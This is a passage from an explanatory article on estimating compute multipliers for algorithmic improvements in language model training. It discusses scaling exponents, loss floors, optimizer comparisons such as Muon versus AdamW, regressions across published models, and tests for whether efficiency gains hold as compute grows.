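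The largest measured change in exponent comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who compared transformers with LSTMs, the network design that transformers replaced. Loss above the floor fell with an exponent of 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Reversing several later improvements to the transformer changed its exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089, and Gundlach and colleagues treat those improvements as having the same value at every scale. That is reasonable within their experiments, but even this small difference would change N by a factor of about 1.9 over a millionfold increase in compute.

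N can also fall and then rise as compute increases. Researchers published one rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text in 2020, and another, the Chinchilla rule, in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the newer rule's advantage over the older one, assuming that the Chinchilla scaling law is correct. Their formula gives an N of 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 1.0 at 10¹⁹ and 7.3 at 10²³, so a test at only 10¹⁹ FLOP would have shown no difference between the rules.

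Yearly progress is harder to estimate when a technique's gain depends on scale. Gundlach's team considered a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, and let compute grow 4.1-fold a year. The multiplier grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary transformers. A forecaster using the LSTM as a reference would therefore report rapid algorithmic progress even in years when no new techniques were invented.

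The paper extrapolates to the largest training runs of 2023 and estimates that all the improvements since the LSTM were together worth 3,360 times more compute. Most of that factor comes from extending lines fitted near 10¹⁶ FLOP to about 10²². If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves still matching the data at 10¹⁶, the estimate would range from 485 to 35,860. The evidence that the transformer's advantage grew with compute is good, but the total could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

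### What loss can't settle

Loss makes links unnecessary and, unlike an exam score, has no ceiling at 100%. Small models that would only guess on a difficult exam still improve measurably at predicting text.

It does have a floor, however, and nobody knows exactly where it is. Published estimates for similar collections of web text range from 1.68 to 2.01. Suppose reference models have losses of 2.90 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 2.70 at 10²¹, and techniques trained with 10²¹ FLOP reach the losses in the table:

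| Assumed floor | N if the technique reaches 2.60 | N if it reaches 2.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 175 |
| 1.7 | 3.8 | 630 |
| 1.9 | 4.0 | 1,280 |

As with score scales, the assumption causes little error near the reference models but a lot far beyond them. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) avoids most of this risk by giving multipliers at a single loss, 2.635, within the fitted range. AdamW needed 1.55 times Muon's compute to reach that loss, with a 95% interval of 1.49 to 1.63. The study assumed a floor of zero, which is harmless for this purpose. The interval covers variation in the fitted points but not the possibility that one optimizer had better settings.

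Loss also depends on the text being predicted. A technique that helps a model predict computer code may not help it predict web pages, so developers often fit a separate reference curve for each validation set. If the technique is a new training dataset, its apparent N can depend mostly on how closely the validation text resembles that dataset.

Lower loss does not always mean better abilities either. At 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues found that Muon had a lower loss than AdamW but averaged 67.0% on ten benchmarks, against AdamW's 67.2%. This is weak evidence against Muon, because an N of 1.1 would add only about 1.4 points on our example curve, and some of the benchmarks are small. Later training can also reverse an advantage. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), models trained with Muon had lower loss before fine-tuning, but those trained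 with AdamW overtook them afterwards if the pretraining data was plentiful. Larger models needed less pretraining data for this to happen.

Loss also doesn't determine which costs to count. Most optimizer comparisons count tokens or the network's own operations and leave out the optimizer's work. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons when both used the same data. On language, AdamW led when the researchers measured training time, because the standard version of Muon spent more than half of that time on the optimizer's calculations. Better implementations reduce this overhead to less than 10%, so the reversal depends on the software and hardware.

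### Evidence from published models

Controlled experiments rarely include models as large as those that companies sell. Data on published models do include them, but those models differ in many ways besides compute.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed 809 models released from late 2022 to early 2025. They fitted

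logit(score) = β log C + period effect + developer effect + remainder

to scores on MMLU-Pro. A tenfold increase in compute raised the logit by 0.79. Later models got as much from their compute as early ones would have got from 7.5 times more. Some developers appeared up to 61 times more efficient than others, and even after allowing for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times more efficient than those at the 10th.

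For the best models, compute accounted for about 80% to 90% of performance. Efficiency gains could still be large, because compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold. If efficiency improved 7.5-fold over the same period, compute would still account for 81% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Differences in compute mattered less among smaller models. The major developers' smallest model able to score 15% (after a correction for guessing) needed 50 times less compute by the end of the period.

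The equation has a single slope, β, so it assumes that the curves for all periods and developers are parallel. Mertens and colleagues therefore can't show that a multiplier of 7.5 holds at every amount of compute. The later period's advantage is about 0.69 logits. If the slope among small models were 0.5 instead of 0.79, the same advantage would be worth 24 times the compute for those models. The *Rosetta Stone* calculation makes a similar assumption by using one value of k throughout.

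Distilled models may account for some of the variation in efficiency, because their compute figures exclude the compute used for the stronger models that produced their training data. The study found weak evidence that developers of larger models had smaller efficiency advantages, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no relationship.

A model with separate slopes can test the assumption. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, did this with more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using the number of parameters instead of compute. They let both the average score and its slope vary with the benchmark, the model's architecture, who contributed it and how they had prepared it for use. They then calculated the reliability of the overall slope β:

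β² / (β² + variance of the slopes)

For raw scores, the reliability was 0.53. The standard deviation of the slopes was therefore 94% of their average, so a single line would describe the data poorly. Some of this variation arises because benchmarks have floors and ceilings in different places. When Hardy and colleagues replaced the raw scores with a general ability estimated from individual questions, the equivalent reliability was 0.97.

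That is encouraging for capability scales, but it doesn't establish that a particular technique has a constant N. The general ability leaves out strengths specific to one benchmark, which are often what a technique improves. A model's contributor also explained about 9% of the variation relevant to rankings, more than its architecture did. Many entries are versions of the same few base models, so they aren't independent evidence.

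### Testing for parallel curves

In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the open-model developer Reflection AI describes testing each proposed change, as Microsoft AI does, on a ladder of models with about 0.3 to 6 billion active parameters (the ones the network uses for each token). The company accepts a change only if N is reliably above 1 across model sizes and the change doesn't hurt stability or benchmark results. It treats differences of under 5% in N as noise and has found little useful signal below half a billion active parameters.

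They also make the small runs repeat their data as often as the final run will. Otherwise, a small model could train only on fresh text while the large one repeats much of its data, and a change that helps only with fresh text would look better than it is. Occasionally, they combine several accepted changes and train the next larger model to see whether the predicted gain appears.

An analyst can turn such a ladder into a test by plotting log₁₀N against log₁₀C and fitting a line. A slope of zero means the curves are parallel. Both recipes need careful tuning, at least at the two ends of the range, because a baseline that gets worse with size produces the same slope as a technique that gets better. The reference ladder also has to extend further than the technique's. To measure an N of 10 at 10²¹ FLOP without extrapolating, the analyst needs a reference model trained with 10²² FLOP.

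Suppose five models span a hundredfold range of compute, N is about 1.4 at each, and each estimate has a standard error of 2.5%. Even if the fitted line is flat, the 95% interval for its slope allows N to rise or fall by about 5% with every tenfold increase in compute. At a thousand times the compute of the largest run, N could be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.7. This range accounts only for chance errors and assumes that the line stays straight.

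Checking whether N changes with compute is much harder when the technique's models are scored on a new benchmark and the reference curve comes from an old one linked to it. If the estimated slope of the link is 10% too high in logits, the technique's curve will look 10% too steep, and a constant N will seem to grow by a factor of 1.26 with every tenfold increase in compute. With a 25% error, about the smallest that Costa's audit could reliably detect, that factor would be 1.8. An analyst who sees N change with compute on linked benchmarks should therefore look for the same trend in loss, or on a single benchmark, before attributing it to the technique.

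Anyone publishing a multiplier should state the range of compute the experiments covered, whether that range refers to the technique's compute or the reference model's, and the score or loss at which the two match. Extending the range by about a factor of ten is reasonable if N shows no trend and the analyst has correctly predicted the result of a larger run. Chen and colleagues tested their curves at eight times the largest compute they had fitted, and Reflection AI's final model used about 15 times the compute of the largest run in its ladder. For a run a thousand times larger, the analyst should give one estimate that holds N constant and another that continues the fitted trend, and label both as projections.
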